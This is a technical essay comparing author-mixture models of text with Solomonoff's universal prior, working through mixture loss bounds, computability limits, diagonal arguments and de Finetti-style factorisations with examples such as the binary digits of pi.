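# Author mixtures and Solomonoff's universal prior as accounts of text prediction

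## Two ideal predictors of text: one averages over authors, the other over programs

Text prediction is the task of assigning a probability to everything that could come next in a text, given what came before. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, start out as text predictors. Developers train them on web pages, books and code, adjusting them to give a higher probability to the text that actually follows. To work out what this training aims at, researchers often compare a network with an ideal predictor, a mathematical object that does the same task with unlimited memory and computing time. One ideal predictor treats a text as the work of an author and averages over the authors who might have written it, with their beliefs, aims and circumstances. Another, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, averages over all the computer programs that might have printed the text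 and gives shorter programs more weight.

Researchers disagree about how the two relate. Both are weighted averages of hypotheses, so the mathematics of such averages applies to each of them.

### Next-symbol prediction and log loss

A predictor is a rule that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next symbol. The symbol may be a letter, a word or a bit, but the theory mostly uses bits, since computers store any text as bits. The product of the probabilities that a predictor gives to each successive symbol of a text is its probability for the whole text. A predictor is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over whole texts, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction*.

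Log loss, measured in bits, is minus log2 of the probability a predictor gave to the symbol that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and about 0.015 bits if it was 0.99. If a predictor gives a symbol probability zero and that symbol turns up, the loss is infinite. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses on the separate symbols add up to minus log2 of the probability the predictor gave to the whole text.

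The excess loss of one predictor over another on the same text is the difference between their total losses. If the first gives the text one-eighth the probability that the second does, its excess loss is 3 bits.

### Mixtures, and what they cost

A mixture is a predictor that averages several hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is itself a predictor, and has a prior weight w(h), the share of belief it gets before any data come in. The weights add up to 1 (or less). The mixture's probability for a text x is

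m(x) = Σ w(h) × h(x), summed over all hypotheses h.

To predict the next symbol, the mixture averages its hypotheses' predictions using their current weights. After each symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Hypotheses that predicted the symbol well therefore gain weight relative to the others.

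*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Suppose the next word is "sentient" and the mixture contains two hypotheses about the author, with invented numbers. An ordinary writer has weight 0.99 and would use that word here with probability 0.0001. A believer in vegetable minds has weight 0.01 and would use it with probability 0.5. The mixture gives the word a probability of 0.000099 + 0.005, or about 0.0051, which is a loss of 7.62 bits. The believer's weight then rises to 0.005 divided by 0.0051, about 0.98, and from there on the mixture predicts almost as the believer would.

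The believer hypothesis alone would have cost 1 bit, so the mixture's excess loss is 6.62 bits. There is a ceiling on this number, and the proof takes two lines:

m(x) ≥ w(h) × h(x), because the sum contains this term and no term is negative;

hence −log2 m(x) − (−log2 h(x)) ≤ −log2 w(h).

The excess loss of a mixture against any of its members is at most minus log2 of that member's prior weight. This bound is 3.32 bits for a member with weight 0.10, 10 bits for one with weight 1/1024, and 6.64 bits for the rutabaga believer. The mixture lost nearly all of those 6.64 bits on a single word.

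The ceiling applies to the total over the whole text, however long, so ten bits spread over a thousand words is a hundredth of a bit per word. It holds for every text, even if none of the hypotheses is true. If one of them is true, the mixture's predictions also converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. If all the hypotheses predict badly, the mixture is guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best of them, so its performance depends on which hypotheses it includes and how it weights them.

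### The mixture over programs

Solomonoff's answer was to put in everything a computer could do. His own presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave it a precise form around 1970. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other machine once it has read a description of it. U reads its input one bit at a time, never going back, and writes its output the same way. The universal prior, which Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, writes in this form, is

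M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all minimal programs p that make U print an output beginning with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and "minimal" means that no shorter opening part of p already makes U print x, which prevents double counting. A fair coin tossed ℓ(p) times spells out p with probability 2^−ℓ(p), so M(x) is the probability that U, given coin tosses as input, prints something that begins with x.

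A very short program can print a million zeros. If that program is 50 bits long, Solomonoff's universal prior M gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^−50, so M's total log loss on it is at most 50 bits. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself, so M's log loss on it is about a million bits.

Although the formula sums over programs, M is also a mixture of predictors in the sense above. When a program begins with U's code for some machine V, U runs the rest of the program as input to V. Grouping programs by these opening codes makes M a weighted average over all machines, in which a machine whose code is n bits long has weight 2^−n. As before, it follows that M's loss on any text is at most n bits more than that of the predictor the machine defines. For a predictor that takes a megabyte to describe, this limit is about 8 million bits, which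 is too large to be useful for a single page but negligible for a corpus of a trillion words.

Nobody can compute M exactly, because that would require finding every program whose output begins with x. Running such a program long enough will show that it prints x. But a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be about to start or may loop forever, and no general method can tell which. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when x appears. The running total climbs towards M(x), but nothing shows how far it still has to go. Next-symbol probabilities are harder to approximate, since each is a ratio of two such totals and can move up or down as both climb. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure approximates these probabilities even from below. A better definition would not help, because an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary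 Putnam rules out any computable predictor that eventually detects every computable pattern.

Programs that stall also have a smaller effect. Some print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities M gives to the possible continuations of x can add up to less than the probability of x itself. This makes M a semimeasure. One can rescale M to correct this, but the rescaled version is no easier to compute.

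The other problem with M is that it depends on the choice of universal computer, U. Any universal computer can imitate another after reading a translator program, so switching computers changes the log loss on any text by at most the length of a translator. Defenders of the theory cite this result, the invariance theorem, as a reason not to worry, but the translator can be arbitrarily long, depending on the computers chosen. Someone could build a universal computer on which the single bit 0 prints the whole King James Bible and the bit 1 makes it run as an ordinary universal computer. On that machine the Bible has a probability of at least 1/2. As Sterkenburg points out, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give to one particular text "can be literally anything". For two fixed computers, the average losses per symbol do converge as the text gets longer, so the choice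 of computer matters much less for a large corpus than for a web page of 500 words.

### The mixture over authors

The author mixture models writers with a scheme that Andreas took from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which an agent's beliefs and desires lead to intentions, and intentions lead to actions. Beliefs represent the current state of the world, for instance as a probability for each possible state. Desires are a ranking of possible future states. A writer's intention is what they mean to convey to a reader in order to bring about a desired state.

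Andreas models a corpus of text as the result of three draws. First, draw an author with beliefs b and desires d from a population. Next, draw an intention i that fits those beliefs and desires. Finally, draw the text x that carries out the intention. The probability of a text is then

A(x) = Σ P(b, d) × P(i | b, d) × P(x | i), summed over all b, d and i.

The predictor that averages over authors is a mixture whose hypotheses are kinds of author, each with a prior weight equal to its share of the population. It infers who is writing by applying Bayes' rule to latent variables, which shape the text but do not appear in it. Andreas tested the idea on a small network trained on an artificial encyclopaedia whose writers held conflicting beliefs, and argued that it is relevant to real language models.

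Andreas notes in a footnote that the scheme omits emotion and other parts of mental life beyond belief and desire, text written with no particular intention to communicate, and automatically generated text. Web corpora contain plenty of automatically generated text, and an author mixture needs some hypothesis to cover it, however little that hypothesis resembles a person. The three draws also leave out the world, although it appears in Andreas's description as what beliefs are about. If a million authors agree that Paris is in France, the equations trace the agreement to the make-up of the population but don't explain how it came about.

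The scheme also needs a variable for the author's situation. The same person with the same convictions writes differently to a landlord and to a sister, in 1910 and in 2020, in an exam and in a group chat. Let c stand for these circumstances, and let them bear on both the choice of intention and the wording:

A(x) = Σ P(b, d, c) × P(i | b, d, c) × P(x | i, c).

*Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022) uses "situation" for the state of affairs that a text describes, such as which doors are locked in a text-adventure game, whereas c refers to the circumstances in which someone wrote the text. The paper treats the situation as a latent variable that a model infers from the text so far and then uses to predict what follows. This situation is a small set of facts about the things under discussion, well short of a complete world. Fine-tuning a language model to predict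 such facts as well as text, with 500 annotated examples, reduced coherence errors by 4% in the adventure games and by 7% on a set of short stories.

Adding variables divides authors into finer kinds with smaller weights. If a precise combination of beliefs, aims and circumstances has weight 2^−40, the mixture may need up to 40 bits to identify it. If the precise description then saves a tenth of a bit per word over a coarse one, it takes 400 words to make up for those 40 bits.

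### Special case, rival, or division into parts

There are three candidate accounts of how the author mixture stands to the universal prior.

One account treats the author mixture as a special case of Solomonoff's universal prior. On this account, the mixture is one of the hypotheses the prior averages over, and the length of the program that computes it determines its weight.

On the rival account, the two predictors give substantially different probabilities to the same continuations of a text, so evidence about that text can support one over the other.

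The division account splits the universal prior's weight for a text into three factors: a weight for a world, a weight for an author in that world and a weight for a document by that author. The split requires a few extra bits, but it lets each factor be studied separately.

These accounts can overlap. A hypothesis inside the universal prior may also be a natural factor of it, and a special case can make different predictions from the whole prior. The division account has a precedent in Young, who points out that the plain universal prior predicts a single sequence and has no training step. One can join the documents of a corpus into one sequence, but their order may then carry information that none of them contains, for example if someone has sorted them. Young instead uses a two-level mixture, in which the upper level holds a weight for each universal computer and each new document shifts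 those weights. Young proves that this gives the same class of predictors as Solomonoff's prior, so the extra level changes how the prior is organised but not the range of possible predictors.

### What the ideal predictor is, and what a trained network does

Much of the argument over the two pictures confuses a mathematical question with a question about machines. The mathematical question is what the ideal predictor of web text would be. Suppose that each text comes from a source, and that the sources occur with certain frequencies. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, restate a known result: the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the mixture of those sources, weighted by their frequencies. If the sources are authors drawn from a population, the ideal predictor is the mixture of authors weighted by their true shares of that population, and the universal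 prior cannot have a lower expected loss.

The universal prior is ideal in a different sense. Someone who knows nothing about the population can use it and be sure of losing at most a fixed number of bits relative to any computable account of where the texts come from. So "ideal" may mean best for someone who knows how the text arises or safest for someone who doesn't, and people who disagree about which picture is right sometimes mean different things by the word.

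What a trained network does is a separate matter. A network has a limited size, does a limited amount of computation for each symbol, and comes out of an imperfect training process, so it only approximates the mixture. Li and Teng work out what this does to the guarantees. Let η be the network's expected excess loss over the exact mixture, in bits, over a whole sequence. On texts from a source with prior weight w, the network's expected excess loss against that source is at most

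e/(e − 1) × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

With η at a tenth of a bit, the ceiling is about 7 bits for a source of weight 0.10 and about 178 bits for a source of weight 1/1024, compared with 10 bits for the latter under the exact mixture. These are worst cases, but Li and Teng show that under the universal prior the η/w term is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many sources. Averaged over sources according to their weights, the increase in their main measure of error (the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities) is only of order η. A network can thus be close to ideal on most text and far from it on rare authors or programs, so a theorem about the ideal predictor is weak evidence about a network's behaviour in unusual cases.

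Researchers disagree about whether trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, hold that training to reduce prediction loss approximates the universal prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. Sterkenburg doubts that the claim of approximation has much content as it stands. For any computable method, one can choose a universal computer and limits on running time under which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. To make the claim falsifiable, one has to fix the computer and the limits before comparing predictions.

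The same complaint applies to the author picture. Any predictor is an author mixture with a single author, who is defined to write exactly as the predictor predicts. The picture has content only if we specify which author variables a network tracks and what they do. Andreas deliberately claims only that current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that these representations influence what the model predicts. Researchers can test both claims by reading such variables from a network's internal activations and altering them to see whether the output changes.

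A base model, trained only to predict text, is a fairer test of either ideal predictor than the assistant that developers make from it by further training on dialogues, because that later training no longer aims at prediction alone. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) draw this distinction in *The Persona Selection Model*, a recent statement of the author picture that credits Andreas among others. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems, and that the further training selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete this account of assistants is.

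## What the theorems say about whether author mixtures are a special case

Any author mixture that a computer can calculate is one of the hypotheses the universal prior averages over so, by the bound on a mixture's excess loss, the universal prior's loss on any text exceeds the author mixture's by at most a fixed number of bits. But however many authors a computable mixture includes, there are sequences on which its loss exceeds the universal prior's by a margin that grows without limit.

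### Containment

Picture the author population as a program that simulates it. The program reads a stream of coin tosses, uses some of them to draw an author's beliefs, aims and circumstances, and uses others to draw an intention and then the words. Given random tosses, it prints a text beginning with x with probability A(x). The program defines one of the machines that the universal computer U can imitate, and if the machine's code is n bits long, M gives it weight 2^−n. Hence, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove for any such machine,

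M(x) ≥ 2^−n × A(x), for every text x.

The upper bound on M's excess loss is tightest when n is the length of the shortest program for the author population, which is the population's Kolmogorov complexity on U.

This inequality holds wherever x comes from. If x comes from the population, A has the lowest expected loss of any predictor, and M's total expected loss on the corpus exceeds A's by between 0 and n bits. This limits the number of words on which M can do much worse than A. For example, if n is 12.5 million bits and the corpus has a trillion words, M's expected excess loss can reach a hundredth of a bit on at most 1.25 billion words, or one in 800.

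The proof works only if some program can simulate the population, or at least approximate it from below. Any author mixture that a researcher builds on a computer meets this condition. Applying the proof to real people amounts to assuming that nature is computable, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

### How large the constant is for real people

No general method can find the length of the shortest program, so nobody can say exactly how large n is for humanity. Any working program would set an upper limit on n, though, and there are estimates for some of what the program would have to contain.

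One ingredient is knowledge of the language. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language. Most of this is word meanings, and very little is grammar. Spread over a novel of 100,000 words, that is 125 bits per word. Guessing at random among a million words takes only 20 bits per word, so the guarantee is useless for a single novel. Over 125 million words, the figure falls to a tenth of a bit per word, and over a trillion words to about a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

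A population also has beliefs, aims and circumstances, but the program only has to describe how people vary. Listing these traits person by person would take 10^17 bits (eight billion people at 12.5 million bits each), or 100,000 bits for every word of a trillion-word corpus. The mixture can instead infer a particular writer's peculiarities from the text, which adds log loss, but A incurs that loss too. If a description of human variety took a thousand times as many bits as one adult's English, which is a guess, n would be 12.5 billion bits, or only about a hundredth of a bit per word over a trillion words.

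The inequality holds for every computable population at once, so the universal prior does not depend on a single description, and M's loss is at most the smallest value of n plus the population's own loss. On a small corpus, that minimum may come from a crude population with a few dozen stock characters. With more text, finer distinctions can reduce the population's loss by more than they add to n.

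A different program might simulate the physical world and read off what its inhabitants write. *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe* estimates that the basic physical law would take at most 10 or 20 Mb to state, textbooks included.

A physical law of 10 or 20 Mb would fit on one CD, but the law alone predicts few particular facts. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) says a complete theory must also specify the initial conditions, the observer's location and what the observer can perceive. For text, that means specifying where in the simulation the writers are and how to turn their marks into symbols. Picking out one star among 10^24 takes only about 80 bits. The accidents of history take more bits, because physics doesn't determine that "dog" is the English word for a dog. Either the program has to contain such facts or the predictor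 has to learn them from the corpus, so a physical description makes n smaller partly by moving bits into the log loss.

### Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence

The converse would require a computable author mixture whose loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the universal prior's on every text. Putnam's diagonal argument, which he made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction, rules this out. Sterkenburg's short version builds a sequence against any given computable predictor by choosing, at each step, a 0 or 1 to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit on every digit. Because the predictor is computable, a program can generate the sequence, and the universal prior's loss on it never exceeds that program's length.

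Consider a mixture of three equally weighted authors. A random typist tosses a coin for each digit. A repeater tosses a coin for the first digit and then writes that digit forever. An alternator tosses a coin for the first digit and then switches between 0 and 1. In this example, the recipe writes 0 whenever 0 and 1 are equally probable.

The first digit is a tie, so the recipe writes 0. The repeater now predicts 0 and the alternator predicts 1, which is another tie, so the recipe writes 0 again. That eliminates the alternator and leaves the repeater with weight 2/3 and the typist with 1/3. The mixture gives a third 0 probability 5/6, so the recipe writes 1, which eliminates the repeater. Only the typist remains, so every later digit is a tie and the recipe writes 0 forever. The sequence is therefore 0, 0, 1 followed by zeros, and the mixture loses 1 bit on each zero after the 1.

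One could fix this by adding a repeater who occasionally slips. But the new mixture is also computable, so the same recipe produces another sequence that defeats it. A mixture of every computable author would leave nobody out, but it is not computable, because no program can list exactly the programs that always finish. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem by also including programs that may never finish. A program can list this larger set, and the mixture over it belongs to the class it averages over, at least in the sense that a program can approximate its probabilities from below.

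The sequences that defeat a predictor need not be much more complicated than the predictor. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* studies predictors that guess the next digit rather than give probabilities, and counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For each computable predictor, Legg constructs a sequence on which it gets every digit wrong, using a program only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor's own. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must take about n bits to describe. A predictor based on a short description of humanity can learn many texts, including some very complicated ones, but not every text as complicated as that description.

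### A thousand digits of pi

The binary digits of pi begin 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. When the mixture of typist, repeater and alternator predicts the first thousand digits, the second digit rules out the alternator and the third rules out the repeater. The typist has prior weight 1/3 and gives these thousand digits probability 2^−1000, so the mixture's loss is 1,000 + log2 3, or about 1,001.6 bits.

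If the shortest program for pi on the chosen universal computer takes 200 bits, the universal prior gives the thousand digits a probability of at least 2^−200, so its loss is at most 200 bits.

The universal prior has no real lead before roughly the 200th binary digit of pi, because until then it takes fewer bits to explain the digits as random than as pi. Ignoring the few bits needed to describe a random typist, the universal prior gives the correct next digit a probability of 0.5005 after 190 digits and 0.9995 after 210.

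If we add a fourth author, with weight 2^−20, who runs a program for pi and pastes in its output, the mixture gives the thousand digits a probability slightly above 2^−20, and its loss drops from about 1,000 bits to 20. The table gives the total loss in bits as the digits come in.

| Digits so far | Three authors | With the paster added | Universal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6 | 11.6 | about 10 |
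| 20 | 21.6 | 19.6 | about 20 |
| 100 | 101.6 | 20.0 | about 100 |
| 200 | 201.6 | 20.0 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,001.6 | 20.0 | about 200 |

The universal prior now trails the author mixture by 180 bits. This is consistent with containment, since any program for the new population must be able to produce pi, and the inequality implies that such a program is at least about 180 bits long. The author mixture starts ahead because whoever chose the authors already knew that people write out pi.

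### Authors who run programs

The paster knows one program. Suppose the fourth author instead types random bits into the universal computer U and pastes the output. This author's text has exactly the distribution M, so the mixture gives any text x a probability of at least 2^−20 × M(x). On the digits of pi, the mixture's loss is about 220 bits, with 20 for the author and 200 for the program.

On every text, the universal prior's loss is at most 20 bits lower than the author mixture's and at most n bits higher, where n is the length of the code for the mixture. Both can therefore learn the same patterns, but they weight them differently, so they need different amounts of text to recognise a given pattern.

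Solomonoff's construction feeds random bits to a universal computer. Levin's lists every distribution that a program can approximate from below, including defective ones whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and averages them with positive weights that a program can also approximate from below. Earlier authors knew that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. In their main theorem, Wood and colleagues prove the stronger result that both define exactly the same set of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty text.

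Grouping programs by their opening codes turns Solomonoff's construction into Levin's. Conversely, we can build a computer from a list of weights. Each weight can be written as a sum of powers of one half, and its distribution gets one codeword for each power. A distribution of weight 3/8, which is 1/4 + 1/8, gets a codeword of two bits and another of three. A weight of 1/3 needs infinitely many codewords, of two bits, four bits, six bits and so on. The new computer reads a codeword and then imitates the machine for that distribution. When the input bits are random, it picks each distribution with probability equal to its original weight.

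An author mixture that includes the random programmer fits Levin's description, since it gives positive weight to every distribution that M does. By the theorem, it is the universal prior of some universal computer. On that computer, the human population has a very short code. People who favour the author picture and those who favour the program picture could therefore be describing the same predictor and disagreeing only about which computer to write the programs for.

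The theorem also weakens the idea that the universal prior is fundamentally about short programs. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg shows that the coin tosses can be replaced by any computable source of randomness that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability, without changing the resulting set of priors. An input's length then no longer determines its probability. He argues that the prior is guaranteed to predict well because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. I think this goes a little too far for the question here, since the weights determine how soon a predictor recognises pi.

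A predictor can also have the same guarantees as the universal prior without being a universal prior. Wood and colleagues construct one that always prints at least one digit, whereas every universal prior gives some probability to programs that print nothing. An author mixture in which every author writes something could be another example, and its predictions would be no worse for excluding blank texts.

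### What limits on authors add

The random programmer makes the author account so broad that it excludes nothing. The account has definite content only if authors have limits. The most important are limits on computing power, on beliefs and on how often people write a given thing.

Real authors do not let programs run for ever. If the programmer gives up after a fixed number of steps per digit, the mixture becomes computable again and the diagonal argument applies. Legg notes that his results also hold for measures of complexity that count computing time, provided that swapping a 0 for a 1 adds little complexity. A sequence that defeats a time-limited mixture therefore takes barely longer to generate, digit by digit, than the mixture takes to predict it. So an author mixture with a stated time limit will never learn to predict some regular sequences, even though the universal prior eventually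 would.

Beliefs matter because people write what they take to be true. Someone who thinks pi is 22/7 and converts it to binary gets the first ten digits right, then a 1 where pi has a 0, then 001 repeating forever. Both accounts give this continuation some weight before the eleventh digit arrives. In the universal prior, its weight depends on the length of the programs that print it, and a repeating pattern has short ones. In the author mixture, it depends on how many people hold the belief and how often they write it out in binary. Finding that schoolbooks commonly taught 22/7 would change the author mixture's prior weights but not the universal prior's.

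The remaining weights come from how often people write each kind of document. If about one document in a million consists of the binary digits of pi, the paster gets a weight of 2^−20, and the mixture becomes confident after about 18 digits. The universal prior needs about 200 under the assumed program length. But the universal prior does better on a document that starts at the 5,000th binary digit of pi, where hardly anyone would begin. A program can state that starting point in about 21 extra bits, using a standard code for whole numbers that Legg describes, so the universal prior loses about 221 bits. The mixture with only the original paster relies on the typist and loses about 1,000 bits.

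A sequence that is common among people but long to program favours the author mixture, and one that is short to program but rare among people favours the universal prior. Once we specify the authors' limits and the universal computer, the two accounts make different predictions about the same digits.

### Authors who are themselves ideal reasoners

Containment fails for authors whom no program can simulate. For example, an author could check the universal prior's probabilities before each digit and write a digit whose probability is at most 1/2. The universal prior would then lose at least 1 bit on every digit, while a predictor that knew the author's method would lose nothing. No human could write this way, because nobody can compute those probabilities.

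A milder version arises whenever authors predict one another. A negotiator drafts a letter by working out how the other side will reply, and that reply depends on what the other side expects of the negotiator. If each simulates the other exactly, the simulations never end. Game theorists call the underlying difficulty the grain of truth problem, after work by Kalai and Lehrer in 1993. A player whose prior gives some weight to the opponents' actual strategies has a grain of truth, and can learn to predict them. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the class they face.

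*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class with this property for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to uncertainty over these strategies is always another of them. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property, because the best reply may then lie outside the class. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, since "a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment". The same is true of predictors, since the mixture of all computable authors is not a computable author.

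Their solution for large classes gives every player access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. When asked whether a program prints 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. This prevents a contradiction when a program asks whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the random answer is allowed.

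With such an oracle, a single class contains all computable strategies and the best replies to uncertainty over that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also show that a program can approximate a suitable oracle, although nobody can tell at any given moment how close the approximation is. An author mixture that includes ideal reasoners is therefore coherent, but it lies outside the class of computable mixtures that the containment inequality covers.

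### Computable approximations need not agree

Trained networks are computable, so an argument by Neth, which Sterkenburg cites, is also relevant. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer worries about the choice of computer by pointing out that the priors for different computers converge with probability 1 on the same predictions as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that one can approximate it. Neth argues that these two replies undermine each other.

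Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior may go on disagreeing however much text they see. The convergence theorem requires that neither prior rule out anything to which the other gives positive probability, and computable approximations need not meet this condition. By the diagonal argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero, in the limit, to some infinite computable sequence, and different predictors can fail on different sequences. Anyone who replaces the uncomputable prior with an approximation therefore can't rely on convergence and has to defend the approximation's particular weights.

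## Dividing the universal prior into world, author and document

Splitting the universal prior's weight into factors for a world, an author and a document makes sense only if separate documents share hidden causes. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti found a condition that guarantees they do.

### Exchangeable documents

Documents are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on their order. Exchangeable documents need not be independent. For example, ten reports of a flood make an eleventh more likely, whatever order they come in.

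By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence always behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity θ at random and then drawn every item independently from a distribution that θ fixes. For documents x1 to xn,

P(x1, ..., xn) = the average, over possible θ, of θ(x1) × θ(x2) × ... × θ(xn).

De Finetti proved this in 1931 for sequences of 0s and 1s, where θ is the bias of a coin. Later mathematicians extended it to a wide range of objects, including texts. Freer and Roy (2009) explain in *Computable de Finetti measures* that θ is also unique, apart from events of probability zero, because it is the distribution that the observed frequencies settle on. For a corpus, θ(x) is the share of documents that would read exactly x if the corpus continued forever.

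So the theorem does yield a latent variable, but this variable is not an author. Every document in the corpus shares the same θ, while authors change from one document to the next. θ covers the language, the facts that people write about, and the mix of people who write. An author mixture is one way of spelling out what θ contains:

θ(x) = Σ (share of author a) × P(x | a), summed over all authors a.

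The theorem does not favour this expansion over one by topic, by website or by program.

The same is true when the theorem is applied within a document. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) treat the words of a document as exchangeable. This assumption is false for grammar but tolerable for subject matter, which depends little on word order. The hidden quantity is the document's mixture of topics, such as 70% war and 30% politics. The researchers trained a small network to predict artificial 100-word documents, each drawn from a blend of five topics, and then trained a simple classifier to estimate the blend from the network's internal activations. In the easiest setting, the classifier identified a document's main topic 83% of the time, against 87% for a statistical topic model of the same kind as the one that generated the documents. A network can therefore learn a latent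 variable of the kind de Finetti's theorem describes even when the data has no authors.

### Grouping documents by author

An author variable does appear if the documents come already sorted by author. Suppose that neither the order of the authors nor the order of each author's documents matters. Austin and Panchenko (2013), in *A hierarchical version of the de Finetti and Aldous-Hoover representations*, prove that one can then generate document d by author a as

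x(a, d) = f(v, v_a, v_ad),

where f is a fixed function and the three inputs are independent random numbers. Every document shares v, all the documents by author a share v_a, and v_ad belongs to one document. This looks very like a division into world, author and document.

However, the theorem assumes the grouping, so somebody has to know who wrote what. If we group the same documents by website, the theorem gives one variable per website. The variable v stands for anything that all the documents share, including English grammar and popular errors as well as the state of the world.

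Austin and Panchenko also cover data grouped in two ways at once. If a thousand people each answer the same hundred questions, and neither the order of the people nor the order of the questions matters, then each answer depends on a variable shared by everyone, one for the person, one for the question and one for that particular answer. People who have nothing else in common share the question's variable, so it is the closest thing in these theorems to a world variable. But it would still capture whatever people tend to say about the question, whether or not it is true.

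### A prior over universal computers

Young arrives at the two-level mixture over universal computers by applying de Finetti's idea to Solomonoff's prior, and calls it Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction. Each computer U has a weight H(U) and defines its own Solomonoff prior, P_U. The probability of a single text is the weighted average of these priors. For a corpus X of several documents, it is

P_H(X) = Σ H(U) × P_U(x1) × P_U(x2) × ... × P_U(xn), summed over all U.

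The documents are independent given the computer, so the computer has the same role as θ. Each document shifts weight towards the computers that can produce it with a short program, which is Young's model of training.

The proof that these mixtures are exactly the Solomonoff priors, when they predict a single text, has two directions. One is easy, because an average of averages is an average. For the other direction, take any Solomonoff prior ξ and any two-level mixture c. Since ξ averages over everything that a program can approximate from below, it already gives c some weight. Remove a part δ of that weight and scale up everything that remains by 1/(1 − δ). The result, ξ′, is another Solomonoff prior, because every hypothesis in it still has positive weight. Putting back what we removed gives

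(1 − δ)ξ′ + δc = ξ.

The upper level averages over all Solomonoff priors, including ξ′. The left-hand side is therefore a two-level mixture, and it equals ξ.

The proof also shows that the theorem requires little of the upper level. If ξ gives c a weight of 2^−20, then δ is smaller than that, and the two-level mixture is hierarchical only in form, because it puts more than 99.9999% of its weight on a single computer.

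A given two-level mixture and a given Solomonoff prior can also predict differently, even though the two classes are equal. The mixture matches the Solomonoff prior of some computer, but that may not be the computer anyone had in mind. The theorem concerns only the first document, while training depends on the later ones. Two hierarchical priors can agree on every possible first document and learn at completely different rates from then on. Suppose, for example, that one person is sure a coin is fair, while another thinks it equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. After one head, the first person still says 1/2 and the second says 1.

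### Costs paid once and costs paid for every document

If one of the listed machines computes the source of the documents, and that machine has weight h, then by the usual bound for mixtures the total excess loss of P_H against the source is at most log2(1/h) bits, however many documents there are. The average excess per document therefore shrinks to zero as the corpus grows. With h = 2^−1,000,000, it is at most one bit over a million documents and a thousandth of a bit over a billion.

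A difficulty arises when the source, such as an ordinary population of writers, is not a universal computer. In a footnote, Young chooses a universal computer U that can imitate the source after reading a code of ℓ bits, and gives the source the weight 2^−ℓ × H(U). This is correct for a single text but undercounts on a corpus, because each document is a fresh run of U, which has to read the code again. With a code of 1,000 bits, the argument allows an excess of 1,000 bits on every document, so the average excess per document never shrinks. Putting non-universal machines on the upper list too, which Young's equivalence theorem permits, solves this. The source then has its own weight, which is counted only once for the whole corpus.

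Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), which Young does not cite, had already given a formula for unordered sets of texts that avoids the problem. For each source that a program can describe, the formula multiplies together the probabilities that the source gives to the documents, then averages these products over all the sources. If the shortest description of the true source has k bits, the expected squared error in the predicted probabilities, added up over every symbol of every document, is less than k × ln 2. For a source of 1,000 bits, the limit on this total is about 693.

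The limit depends on what the source covers. Solomonoff imagines asking a system about algebra until its errors are small and then switching to linguistics. The errors may grow again, because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra. An author who first appears late in a corpus, writing about an unfamiliar subject, has the same effect.

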